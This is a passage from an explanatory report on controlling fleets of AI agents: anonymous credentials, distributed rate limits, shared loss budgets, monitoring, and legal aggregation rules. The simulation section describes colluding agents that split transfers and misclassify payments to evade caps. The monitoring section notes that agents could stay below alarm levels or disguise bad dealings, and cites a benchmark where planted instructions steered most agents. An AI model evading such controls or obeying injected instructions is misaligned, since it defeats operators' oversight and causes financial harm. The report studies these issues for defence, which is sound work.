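Issuing is about 70 times faster with ARC than with the faster type of Privacy Pass, but checking each use takes longer. As Cloudflare acknowledges, the main reason to use ARC and ACT is therefore what they can do rather than their speed.

### Fifty agents with a limit of 100

Suppose a site allows each user 100 requests an hour, and one user runs 50 agents that each try to send four in that hour, 200 in total. Each exchange with the site takes a fifth of a second. If the site applied the limit to each agent separately, the agents could send up to 5,000 requests an hour, so all 200 would get through.

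| Scheme | What the 50 agents can do | What the site can do |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Send all 200, unless the platform as a whole is over its limit | Limit or block the platform, but not this user |
| Privacy Pass | Send 100, as fast as they like, but these tokens are then used up for other sites too | Refuse a request, but not cancel the remaining tokens |
| ARC | Send 100, as fast as they like, and another 100 at each other site | Refuse a request, but not cancel the credential |
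| ACT | Send up to 100, one at a time, which takes at least 20 seconds | Charge more for heavy requests, or end access after any request |

Under Privacy Pass and ARC, somebody has to divide the 100 uses among the agents. ARC numbers the uses from 1 to 100, and two agents that pick the same number look like one agent trying to use it twice. The user's software could give each agent two numbers, but an agent that needed four requests would then stop halfway while another agent's numbers went unused.

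Under ACT, the user's 50 agents share one token and have to queue for it. If an agent crashes after spending the token but before saving the replacement, the other 49 may lose access to the remaining credits. An issuer could avoid the queue by giving the user 50 tokens with two credits each, but a site that caught one agent misbehaving could then withdraw only that agent's two credits.

### PACT

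These schemes control how a party uses its credentials, but not how many it can obtain. Limiting the number requires something scarce, because a party can otherwise easily create more identities.

A limit could be tied to hardware. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, let an Apple device prove to a site that it is genuine. Google proposed a broader check of devices and browsers, Web Environment Integrity, and abandoned it in 2023. Mozilla objects to both because they let manufacturers decide which devices and software people may use on the web.

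In June 2026 Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced an alternative called Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, according to Techzine's *Cloudflare and browsers launch PACT to against bot abuse*. In Mozilla's description, PACT has four main parts:

- An anchor is a service that knows something scarce about the user, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number.
- An endorsement is a single-use token with which the anchor vouches for the user.
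- A moderator sets the limits for one or more sites and decides which anchors to trust. Often it is the site itself.
- A credential is what the moderator gives the user in exchange for an endorsement. It holds a hidden balance, as in ACT, that the moderator can raise or lower.

Suppose a woman with a VPN subscription visits a newspaper's website for the first time. Her VPN company has already given her browser an endorsement, which the browser exchanges for a credential good for 50 pages. The newspaper can add to the balance if she reads normally, and can stop renewing the credential if her browser starts to copy the whole archive.

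The newspaper learns that an anchor it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one. Mozilla wants to hide the anchor's identity because a list of someone's anchors would show which services they use, and might be unusual enough to identify them. The drawback is that the newspaper has to give all newcomers the same starting balance, which must be safe for its weakest anchor.

Moderators who accept more anchors let in more honest readers, but they may also let abusers make more requests. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) note in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, the technical draft behind PACT, that someone with E endorsements who can make X requests before losing a credential can make X × E requests in total. If the newspaper allows 50 pages per credential, an abusive visitor with endorsements from five anchors gets 250 pages.

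An AI agent can take part by carrying its user's credential. The site may then not know that an agent is involved, and the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Alternatively, the agent's operator can become an anchor and vouch for its own agents, and each moderator can decide whether to trust that operator.

Having agents carry their user's credential works poorly for a large fleet. Each use replaces the credential, as in ACT, and the browser must not offer the same credential in two places at once, because that would allow tracking. Fifty agents on fifty sites that share a moderator would have to take turns, unless their user had more endorsements.

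### Credentials that count people

One person can have several subscriptions and phone numbers. Personhood credentials, which Adler, Hitzig, Jain and others proposed in 2024, are meant to let sites count people instead. Each issuer gives at most one credential to each eligible person, who can then prove to a site that they are a person without revealing their identity.

World ID verifies people by scanning their irises with a special device. A site receives a proof that the visitor is a unique person, along with a code that is different in each context, so the site can recognise a returning visitor but can't follow them elsewhere. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that the company behind World ID counts about 18 million verified people.

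Porcelli objects to basing access on a biometric scan by a private company and proposes using government identity instead. Every EU country has to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026. In the proposal, a person shows the wallet to an issuer, which signs at most k blind tokens valid for a set period. The person's browser spends one token to start a session at a site. The site learns that a person vouches for the browser, but not which person.

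The person may also let an agent use the tokens. The proposal is meant to exclude only programs that nobody vouches for.

How well this protects a site depends on k. Until better wallets exist, the same k tokens have to cover all the sites a person visits, so Porcelli expects issuers to set k well above what reading requires. Suppose k is 100 and a site allows 60 requests a minute in each session. One person's agents could open 100 sessions at once and send 6,000 requests a minute, the site's entire capacity. The owner would need a much lower limit for each session.

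The wallets also can't yet limit a person to k tokens. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and users can get k more by deleting that pseudonym and getting a new one. Porcelli describes a later version in which each person has exactly one pseudonym per site and needs no tokens, but the wallets don't yet support the cryptography for it.

### What is in use

| Scheme | Status in late 2026 |
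|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | An IETF working group has adopted a first draft |
| Privacy Pass | Published standard, in use at Apple, Cloudflare, Google Chrome and the search engine Kagi |
| ARC | Abandoned |
| ACT | Draft, with working demonstration code |
| PACT | Early drafts |
| Personhood credentials in general | Concept |
| World ID | In use |
| Clear Human Web | Proposal that depends on the new EU wallets |

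Privacy Pass is already used where a few companies agreed in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them. PACT would be harder because it would have to work on the open web, among strangers. The IETF has opened a mailing list for the work behind PACT, but the list is not a working group. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the draft that sets out the cryptography, says that the protocols are not final and that some may be removed.

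### Lending and resale

If a credential hides who holds it, no one checking it can tell whether it has changed hands. *The Open Web Doesn't Need Another Trust Oligopoly* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, predicts that PACT would create a market for tokens that people sell or criminals steal from infected computers. An issuer could cap the number of tokens per user, but it would need a stable way to recognize each user. The post expects that requirement to lead back to hardware checks like the ones Mozilla opposes.

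ACT even has a feature that would make such trades safer. A holder can spend zero credits, which replaces the token with a new one that has the same balance and no visible link to the old one. Schlesinger and Katz suggest this as a secure way to pass a token to someone else. A buyer who did this right after the trade would know that the seller could no longer use the credits.

Checking that each member is human doesn't prevent rentals either. Porcelli cites Idena, a network that tested whether its members were human by having them all solve puzzles at the same time. Organisers paid members for access to their accounts, and by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include getting around identity checks, at a median price of $25.

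If people rented out their tokens for $25 each, someone who wanted to appear as 1,000 visitors would pay $25,000 with k = 1. With k = 100, they would need only ten people's tokens, for $250. A larger k allows each person more sessions, but it also makes posing as a crowd cheaper.

Researchers have proposed tokens that would discourage resale, for example by letting the buyer steal the seller's secret key. Nobody has yet built them into Privacy Pass.

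Two parties can also pool their limits while staying within them. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) point out in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* that two clients that use different sites can each use the other's unused allowance. The sites would see nothing unusual.

### Dishonest issuers

An issuer that signs for anyone who asks can defeat the limit at every site that trusts it. Under PACT, someone who stole an anchor's secret key could create unlimited endorsements and exchange each for a new credential. The moderator would see more abuse, but PACT would hide which anchor it came through. Mozilla proposes having browsers send encrypted reports that reveal only each anchor's total share of abuse. Schlesinger and colleagues have not yet written that part of the design.

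In Porcelli's proposal, sites can see which issuer signed each token, so they can stop accepting tokens from a bad issuer, although somebody has to maintain the list of good ones. But if each country had its own issuer, every token would also reveal the visitor's country.

An issuer could also try to track users by signing each person's tokens with a different key, which would let it recognise that person later at a site that cooperated. Porcelli proposes that issuers publish their keys and that the user's software reject any key not on the public list.

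### People and programs without an anchor

Some people have no suitable subscription, account or wallet. Mozilla would let them solve CAPTCHAs or log in instead, so that PACT would leave them no worse off than today. But Mozilla also says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. Sites would probably give CAPTCHA solvers less access than everyone else, because equal access would let bots in.

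Porcelli acknowledges that the EU wallet would exclude anyone who doesn't have one, including residents of other countries and people without a device that can run it. Governments could also cut people off by revoking their identity data, although tokens already issued would work until they expired.

rud.is expects optional tokens to become compulsory in practice. Once most visitors have a token, a visitor without one looks suspicious, and each site has a reason to add more checks. No one has to decide to close the web. The change would be another case of reasonable individual choices adding up to harm. The post warns that security researchers, the Internet Archive, RSS readers and Tor users could all lose access, because they often have no relationship with an issuer.

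The PACT drafts contain one countermeasure. A browser that has a credential should sometimes decline to show it when it isn't required. Sites would then still get ordinary visitors without credentials and have a reason to keep serving them. This could slow the shift toward requiring credentials, but sites could still require them.

### Concentration of power

A few companies could end up deciding who counts as a legitimate visitor. To prevent this, Mozilla would let each site choose its moderator and each moderator choose its anchors. But Schlesinger and colleagues concede that larger moderators have an advantage, because they see more of each visitor's behaviour and can enforce one limit across more sites.

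Cloudflare's role deserves scrutiny because it profits both from AI agents, which it hosts, and from controls on them, since it sells bot management that includes limits on individual users. In the current designs of ARC and ACT, the issuer and the site must share a secret key, so by Cloudflare's own account, a credential it issued would work only at sites that use Cloudflare. PACT reduces this problem because any moderator can check an anchor's endorsement without sharing a key.

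rud.is also questions the figures behind the announcement. Cloudflare said that bots make about 58% of web requests, but the post cites a critic who found that this covered only requests for web pages. Across all traffic in the same data, people made about two thirds of requests.

### Companies that lawfully run many agents

A delivery company may have good reason to run 1,000 agents, and a limit designed for one person would stop most of them. If every agent needed a person to vouch for it, the company would have to use its employees' allowances. A company with five employees and 1,000 agents would then be worse off than one with 500 employees and ten agents, no matter how much load their agents caused.

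Under PACT, the company could act as an anchor for its own agents. But it would then decide how many endorsements to give itself, so sites would have little reason to trust it without an outside check.

Rescorla and Barnes suggest having independent attesters vet operators. An attester might check that an operator is a registered company, or charge it $100. The operator could then prove anonymously to any site that it had passed, and sites could set a higher limit for operators approved under a policy for heavy users. Their design relies on ARC, so it would now need a substitute. They acknowledge that it has not had much security analysis.

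The check would also have to be strict. If registration costs $100 and a site allows each registered operator 600 requests a minute, anyone could register ten times for $1,000 and use the site's full capacity of 6,000 requests a minute.

### Anonymity or a name?

The case for anonymity is strong for an ordinary person. A site can protect its servers without knowing who reads which page, and a record of everyone's reading could do serious harm if it leaked or a government demanded it. Anonymity also makes it harder for sites to shut out particular visitors. Rescorla and Barnes want to extend this protection to bots, because a site that can identify every bot can easily favour some over others.

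Anonymous credentials reveal only whether each holder is within a limit. Rescorla and Barnes say their system can't support, among other things, banning specific operators or auditing what a bot has done. Cloudflare notes that an attack may become visible only across many requests, and that unlinkable credentials make those requests harder to connect.

Anthropic linked some of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts through shared payment methods. If each account had used an unlinkable credential, timing and content might still have linked some of them, but there would have been no payment details to compare. Any legal duty on operators also depends on someone being able to find them.

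Companies have a weaker claim to anonymity than people do, since they usually trade under a public name. Sites could therefore treat the two differently, as Porcelli's proposal does by admitting people and self-identified crawlers separately. The owner of the example website might allow each anonymous visitor 6 requests a minute and each named operator 600. A company that wanted to send 600 a minute anonymously would then need 100 credentials. Getting them would be expensive if each person could get only one, but easy if each could get 100.

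## How can an operator keep all its agents within one total?

A company with an allowance of 600 requests a minute at a website has to keep all its agents within that total. It doesn't need credentials to tell them apart, because it starts them and can restrict them to acting through software it controls. If they all ran on one computer, a single token bucket would be enough. But a large fleet runs on many computers, often far apart, and information about what one agent has just done takes time to reach the others.

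### One limit on many machines

Internet companies had this problem long before AI agents. Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007), in *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, give the example of a company that wants to limit a customer to 100 megabits a second across ten data centres. If each centre enforces a limit of 100, the customer can use 1,000 in total. A limit of 10 at each centre keeps the total within 100, but a customer whose traffic all arrives at one centre then gets only a tenth of the allowance.

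The company could send all the traffic through one central limiter. But Torre, Chang and Wang, who later re-implemented the system in *Distributed Rate Limiter*, note that this may be infeasible or too slow.

In distributed rate limiting, each centre has a limiter of its own. The limiter measures local demand and, many times a second, reports to a few other limiters chosen at random. From the reports it receives, it estimates demand across all the centres. Raghavan and colleagues tested two ways of using that estimate:

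- Global random drop: every limiter discards the same fraction of its traffic, (D − L)/D, where D is the total demand and L is the limit. If demand is 125 megabits and the limit is 100, each limiter discards one packet in five.
- Flow proportional share: each limiter gets a share of the limit in proportion to the number of connections it serves, and slow connections count for less. If one limiter serves three fast connections and another serves seven, a limit of 10 megabits splits into 3 and 7.

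Any such system has to trade off accuracy, speed and communication. When traffic moves from one centre to another, the second centre can't safely use the spare capacity until it receives a report of the change. The capacity sits idle until the report arrives, but using it before then may push the total over the limit. More frequent reports reduce the problem but use more bandwidth.

Flow proportional share can manage with older reports, because the number of connections changes more slowly than the flow of packets. In a test with a limit of 50 megabits a second, it stayed close to the limit with as many as 490 limiters, while global random drop failed with more than 50. Each limiter sent about 23 kilobits of reports a second. For 490 limiters that makes about 11 megabits, more than a fifth of the traffic they were limiting. (The paper's own total of 1.4 megabits seems to confuse bytes with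 bits.)

If the limiters lose contact, each may let through the whole limit by itself, so N limiters can let through N times the limit. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that limiters fall back toward fixed shares of 1/N when others stop responding. This keeps the total within the limit but wastes capacity. In a test with ten servers and a limit of 5 megabits, demand moved to only four of the servers. With fixed shares, those four could carry only 2 megabits in total, while flow proportional share delivered the full 5, with occasional bursts above the limit.

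In *Fully Decentralized Emulation of Best-Effort and Processor Sharing Queues*, Stanojević and Shorten later criticised these methods as rules of thumb whose behaviour is unpredictable and hard to analyse, and proposed alternatives with a firmer mathematical basis. Flow proportional share also relies on connections slowing down when the network drops their packets, but an agent may respond to a refusal by trying again at once.

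A brief burst above the limit does little harm to a network, where the average rate matters most. It can do a lot of harm when agents are making payments or deleting files, because slowing down afterwards doesn't undo those actions.

### Two agents and one balance

Suppose two agents share a budget of $100 and each wants to buy something for $60. Both look up the balance, see $100 and go ahead. Together they spend $120, although each checked first. Programmers call this a race condition. It can happen whenever time passes between the check and the payment, and with AI agents several seconds may pass while a model or a supplier responds.

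*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, avoids the problem by distinguishing a check from a reservation. A check rejects a purchase that exceeds the balance but sets no money aside. A reservation deducts the most the purchase could cost before the agent acts, then returns any unused money afterwards. The first agent would reserve $60, leaving only $40 for the second.

Reservations don't solve every problem. If the connection fails during a purchase and nobody can tell whether the purchase went through, *Agent libOS* charges the full reserved amount. If the accounting fails after a payment, the payment is not reversed.

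*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from 2023 to 2026, drawn from the bug reports of 21 open-source projects. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another user lost $235 in four days. Khan searched for projects with such failures, so the list shows that they recur but not how common they are.

Most of these cases didn't involve a race between agents. In a wider set of 110 entries, which also includes requests for missing budget controls, the largest group was 27 entries about agents that kept retrying. Another 11 were about tasks given to several agents at once. These numbers are approximate because two people who classified the causes independently agreed only moderately.

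Khan reproduced the race with three agents that started at the same moment and shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. One call to the model cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69. In the careless version, each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three checked before any cost had been recorded, so they overspent in all 30 trials.

None of the four careful versions overspent in any of their 30 trials:

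| Version | Budget | Agents that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Reservations with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 |
| Reservations with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 |
| Budget split into three equal parts | 60 | None |
| Budget split into three equal parts | 100 | 3 of 3 |

A lock lets only one agent at a time change the balance. Each agent tried to reserve 31 of the 60 units to be safe, so the first reservation left 29, too few for another. When the budget was split, each agent had 20 units and none could reserve enough.

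The 30 trials are weaker evidence than they seem, because Khan turned off the model's randomness and each trial was nearly a repeat of the one before. They show how the race works but don't measure how often it happens. The result also gives no reason to think that any one of the careful versions is safer than the others. Khan's own tool, written in the programming language Rust, has a different advantage. A program in which two agents could spend the same money won't compile, so a programmer can't forget the lock. This protection works only within one program. For budgets shared across machines, Khan recommends a distributed quota service, which brings back the problem of keeping one count in many places.

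The experiment also shows that cautious reservations can block calls that would fit within the budget. The budget of 60 units could have paid for two calls, but only one agent ran. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a call turns out to cost. In a test with real calls and a cap of 5 cents, it refused 18 of 40 tasks with almost a cent left unspent. Counting the text exactly beforehand brings the reservation close to the real cost, but adds about one to two seconds to each call. The estimate may still be too low for some models, because their hidden reasoning is billed and its length is unpredictable.

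### The irreversibility budget

A total is harder to keep when some actions can do more damage than others. An agent can cancel a draft order without loss, but a signed contract may bind the company for years. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes counting the loss from each action that would remain after refunds and other recovery, and keeping one running total for the whole fleet.

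The study's example is a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, at a limited rate. The company is willing to risk losing $250,000 in a trading day. On most days the agents buy at different times and stay within that amount. But a supplier's price alert gives them all a reason to buy at once.

In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the share varies. The system therefore charges 52% of the value, which is more than the loss 95% of the time. For a typical $15,000 order, it charges $7,800, although the average loss is $3,750.

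The check takes place before the order goes out, which makes it a form of admission control. It works as follows:

1. An agent proposes an order. Trusted software identifies the type of action and sets the charge, c. The agent has no say in this.
2. The software looks at three accounts: the agent's, that of the workflow it belongs to, and the company's. For each, it checks that reserved charges + committed charges + c ≤ B, where B is that account's budget.
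3. If any account fails the check, the software refuses the order. Otherwise it reserves c in all three accounts, and the agent can place the order. No other reservation can take place between the check and this step.
4. If the order goes through, the software confirms the reservation and the charge becomes committed. If the agent cancels, the software releases it.

Suppose the company's account already holds $245,000 in charges. A $15,000 order would add a $7,800 charge and bring the total to $252,800, so the software refuses it, even though the order is far below the agent's own cap. If the software doesn't recognise an action, it applies the highest charge that could fit, so an agent can't lower its charge by describing a final payment as refundable.

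Mohammadi simulated 300 trading periods. When only the per-agent limits applied, every order passed its check, yet losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 periods, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With the shared budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged 0.48 times it, or $120,000. The ratio is 0.48 because the charges fill the budget at 52% of each order's value, while the average loss is 25% of that value (25/52 = 0.48).

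Without a shared budget, ten agents kept losses within the tolerance, but 200 lost 9.7 times the tolerance and 1,000 lost 48 times. With the shared budget, losses stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size. The multiples rose without the budget because losses grew in proportion to the number of agents, so 1,000 lost 20 times as much as 50, while the simulation kept the tolerance at $250,000. A real company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate a larger loss.

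The shared budget also limited a deliberate attack. When colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the cap, the limits on each agent let all of it through. The shared budget let through $459,000, however small the orders were. Adding a rule that no agent could use more than 5% of the budget cut this to $200,000.

A circuit breaker, which stops the whole fleet once losses reach the tolerance, did much worse. It nearly worked when it detected losses instantly, with losses reaching 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 time steps, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no shared control. The rush of orders lasted 50 steps, so it was almost over by the time the breaker responded.

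### Blocked orders and wrong prices

The shared budget prevented losses mainly by refusing orders. It let through all the routine orders before the price alert, but only 14% of the orders placed during the rush. Once the rush had used up the budget, routine orders also had to wait until the next period. Some of the refused orders may have been good, since it can make sense to buy before a price rises further.

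A bigger budget would block fewer actions, but when Mohammadi doubled it, up to a third of runs exceeded the tolerance. Other adjustments worked better. Allowing an authority to approve up to 50 extra actions per period let 93% of the orders after the rush go ahead, and added $75,000 of risk that someone had knowingly accepted. When one workflow went wrong and used up the budget, a workflow that was working properly could complete 48% of its work. A separate cap on each workflow raised that to 89%.

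Wrong charges are a more serious weakness because the company may not notice them. When charges were half the correct amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs while the accounts looked fine. Charges four times the correct amount let through only 5% of the proposed value, but the company would notice that and could correct it. When colluding agents got the software to treat final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

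The system sets each charge as if recoveries were independent, but the event that makes every agent buy may also make refunds harder to get. When the average recovery during such a rush fell from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the software detected the rush almost at once. With a delay of five time steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten, the higher charges made no difference.

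Charging each action the 95th percentile of its estimated loss can also understate the expected loss, even if every estimate is correct and the losses are independent. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of destroying records worth $100,000. Nothing is lost in 96% of cases, so the charge is zero. A thousand such actions would use none of the budget, although their expected loss is $4 million. Mohammadi acknowledges that this measure, known as value-at-risk, doesn't always add up properly, and mentions an alternative that does, called expected shortfall. It is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and it would put the charge for this action at $80,000.

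All these results come from a simulation in which a random process generated the orders, with no AI agents involved. The researchers chose how often agents bought, how much the company recovered and what the correct charges were, so the figure of 2.4 reflects their assumptions rather than any real fleet. They also left out refunds, which would free up some of the budget, and did not test the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling. A reservation took only about 3 millionths of a second, but on one computer that kept everything in memory and would have lost it in a crash.

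Recordings of real models give some support to the assumption that one event can set off many agents. In one of two public benchmarks that Mohammadi examined, researchers had planted malicious instructions in shared material. On average, 84% of the agents that came across the same instruction took the same outside action, though their users had given them different tasks. However, the recordings come from tests and don't show how losses would correlate.

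### Other ways to control a fleet

A shared budget has to count and price every action in advance. Other controls need less information, but each leaves something uncovered.

| Control | What the operator must observe | How fast | Who could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Every proposed action and its likely loss | Before each action | Agents that can act outside the system or get a wrong price |
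| Fixed shares | The number of agents | Whenever that number changes | An agent that can start copies with shares of their own |
| Internal prices | The current load and the harm one more action would do | As fast as the load changes | Agents that don't respond to cost |
| Monitoring of the whole fleet | Combined behaviour, including unusual patterns | Before much harm builds up | Agents that stay just below the alarm level |
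| Staggering | Roughly how many agents will react | In advance | An agent that gains by going first |
| Different models | How often the models fail together | Before use, and after every update | An attacker whose message works on all of them |

Fixed shares are the simplest method, and they keep working when the agents can't communicate. But in the purchasing example, dividing the $250,000 among 50 agents would give each one $5,000 in charges. That covers an order of at most about $9,600, while the typical order is $15,000. The company would refuse more than half of all orders even on a quiet day.

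Internal prices charge agents or departments for the load or risk they create, like the congestion charge on a busy road. They work only if the agents respond to the price. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) charged simulated agents for the harm their dealings did to others. As the charge rose, the group's total welfare fell from +262 to −67, while the average harmfulness of the dealings stayed the same. The agents followed fixed scripts, so they paid more without changing their behavior. In related experiments with agents that could adapt, such charges both reduced harm and raised welfare. An operator would have to test whether its agents adapt. A price also doesn't guarantee any particular total, because agents with enough money may all decide to pay.

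Monitoring the whole fleet can reveal problems that nobody thought to set a price for, but it requires combining the data, which companies may not do. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a company with 45 customer service agents, 15 in each of three departments with separate monitoring systems. If all 45 began to grant slightly more refunds, each department might see nothing unusual.

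Choosing what to measure is also difficult. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) warns that alarms based on averages create false confidence, and recommends also tracking how much results vary. Suppose 990 agents fail at 1% of their tasks and 10 agents fail at all of them. The average failure rate is about 2%, which wouldn't trigger an alarm set at 5%.

Aiersilan and Savitt use another statistic, the quality gap. Software estimates the probability that each dealing between agents is beneficial, and the quality gap is the average for accepted dealings minus the average for rejected ones. If accepted dealings average 0.7 and rejected ones 0.8, the gap is −0.1, so the fleet is, on average, rejecting better dealings than it accepts. An operator that looked only at the 0.7 would miss this. But the gap is only as accurate as the estimates, and agents might learn to make bad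 dealings look good.

When monitoring finds a problem, an operator can use circuit breakers that act in stages, first slowing the agents down and then pausing them, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They advise keeping the trigger levels secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below them. The right trigger level is hard to find. In Aiersilan and Savitt's simulations, breakers that were too sensitive destroyed much of the system's value, and a strict combination of controls cut welfare by more than 40% without making the agents safer.

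An operator can also use monitoring to check each action before it happens. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a central policy engine that evaluates each proposed step based on what the agent and the rest of the fleet have already done. A bank could use it to stop information about a pending deal from passing between its advisory agents and its trading agents, even if each message looked harmless. The paper presents a framework but no experiments, so the engine's accuracy and speed are unknown.

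Having people approve important actions doesn't scale well either. If 1,000 agents each ask for approval five times a day and each request takes two minutes, the company needs 21 people who do nothing else. Kaptein and colleagues add that reviewers under time pressure may approve requests without really considering them, and that an agent may already have broken a rule before it reaches the action it asks about.

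Staggering helps when the problem is a peak. If the thousand agents that react to one news item each wait a random time of up to 20 minutes, the website receives about 3,000 requests a minute instead of 60,000. The operator needs to know roughly how many agents will react, but doesn't have to track the load. Staggering doesn't reduce the total, though. Fifty purchasing agents that spread their orders over an afternoon still lose the company $600,000, although the delay gives a slow circuit breaker time to work.

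Using different models helps little when all the agents rely on the same false information, as in the market simulations with a fake headline. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents running models from several companies share a workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

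### When the central count fails

If the central ledger goes down, the operator can either stop every agent or let them continue without a shared limit. As a compromise, the operator can give each machine part of the budget in advance. A company with ten machines might give each one $20,000 of its $250,000 budget and keep the remaining $50,000 in the central ledger. During an outage, the machines could keep spending from their own shares, and the total would stay within $250,000. But one machine might then refuse an urgent order while another still had money left.

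An attacker could also reserve the whole budget in the ledger for orders it never places. The company would lose no money, but the other agents couldn't buy anything. The company can limit the damage by making reservations expire and by capping each agent's share.

An attacker can also get around a budget that resets every day by spreading its orders over several days. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget that reset each period let through 72% of an attack spread over three periods. A single budget for the whole attack period would catch such an attack, but if legitimate agents used it up early, everyone would have to wait much longer for the next one.

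How much of this is worth doing depends on what the agents do. A ledger check that takes a tenth of a second is fast enough for a $15,000 order but far too slow for every packet on a network. For page requests, an approximate count with an occasional overshoot is good enough. For payments and deletions, the company needs an exact count before each action, even though it will sometimes refuse harmless work as a result.

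### Agents that belong to someone else

Even a perfect ledger covers only one operator's agents. Suppose 50 companies each run such a fleet on a $250,000 budget, and all receive the same price alert. Every company stays within its total, but the supplier still gets orders from all 50 at once, because each total limits only one company.

A company can see everything its own agents do and still not know that they are part of a harmful pattern. Reid and colleagues call this the population-scale monitoring gap. Where companies use a shared marketplace, its rules could require them to report incidents, test their agents together and send data to a common monitoring system. But competitors may be reluctant to share such data, and nobody has the authority to require it on the open internet.

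A supplier or website can count all the requests it receives, whoever sent them, and apply its own admission control to the total. But it can't count the requests that go elsewhere. If agents respond to a refusal by turning to the next supplier, that supplier may get the same surge without warning.

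## Who answers when no single agent broke a rule?

If 50 companies' agents swamp one supplier with orders, each company can show that it stayed within its own budget. Whether any of them has to answer for the result depends on whether the law adds their actions together. Lawmakers faced this question in banking, trading and pollution control long before AI agents existed.

### Adding up what one party does

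US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone with $14,000 could try to avoid the report by making two deposits of $7,000. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* therefore treats all of a day's transactions, including those at different branches, as one if the bank "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person".

*Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the reporting rule, considers a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two outlets of a money transfer company. Neither outlet knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both, so it had to file the report. An operator that logs everything its AI agents do is in a similar position to the company. The weakness of a test based on knowledge is that a company with poor records knows less, although FinCEN added that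 the company and its outlets must also watch for suspicious activity.

In another ruling, FinCEN wrote that this rule doesn't require a bank to add up the deposits of separate companies just because one person owns them all.

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split up transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report, even if every deposit is lawful. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every day because that is what the shop takes in commits no offence. A similar rule for AI agents would catch an operator that opened ten accounts to get around a rate limit, but probably not one that used ten agents to finish sooner. It would be hardest to apply if an agent split the work on its own initiative to avoid a limit, because the operator never had that purpose.

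Commodity regulators rely more on control than on knowledge or purpose. They cap how many futures contracts one trader may hold so that nobody can dominate a market. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on Positions* (2018), traders must add up the positions in all accounts whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10%. People who act under "an expressed or implied agreement or understanding" count as one trader.

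A company can keep its positions separate from those of a business it partly owns if, among other conditions, neither knows the other's trading decisions and they use "separately developed and independent trading systems". It is unclear whether two businesses whose agents ran on the same model would qualify, because their mistakes could be highly correlated even if their instructions were separate.

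The same regulation requires anyone who controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" to add up the positions in them, even if an exemption would otherwise apply. This requirement doesn't cover unrelated traders who happen to trade alike. According to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025), the regulator's staff will not recommend enforcing the clause unless a trader is wilfully evading the limits, so in practice it has become another test of purpose.

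### Putting the duty on a gatekeeper

Most investors reach a stock exchange through a broker, so regulators can require the broker to check their orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission did this in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to set financial thresholds in advance for each customer's combined orders and for the broker as a whole, and to block any order that would exceed them. If a customer runs 50 trading agents through one broker, they therefore all share one customer threshold.

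Brokers must also block orders that look like errors or duplicates. They have to keep the financial checks under their "direct and exclusive control", and each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

The rule can apply even when nobody deliberately does anything wrong. In 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million the next year. The violation was Knight's lack of adequate controls, so the SEC didn't have to identify an improper order.

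A gatekeeper rule depends on the gatekeeper doing the job well. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, lists brokers' failings, such as setting unreasonable daily limits for customers and relying on outside vendors' tools without understanding them. The limits also protect the broker's finances, not the market. A customer with accounts at ten brokers has ten limits, and the rule doesn't require any broker to add them up.

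### Fixing the total and dividing it

The US Clean Water Act starts from the total. When a river or lake fails its quality standard, the state works out how much of the pollutant the water can take, which is called the total maximum daily load, or TMDL. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the formula:

TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS.

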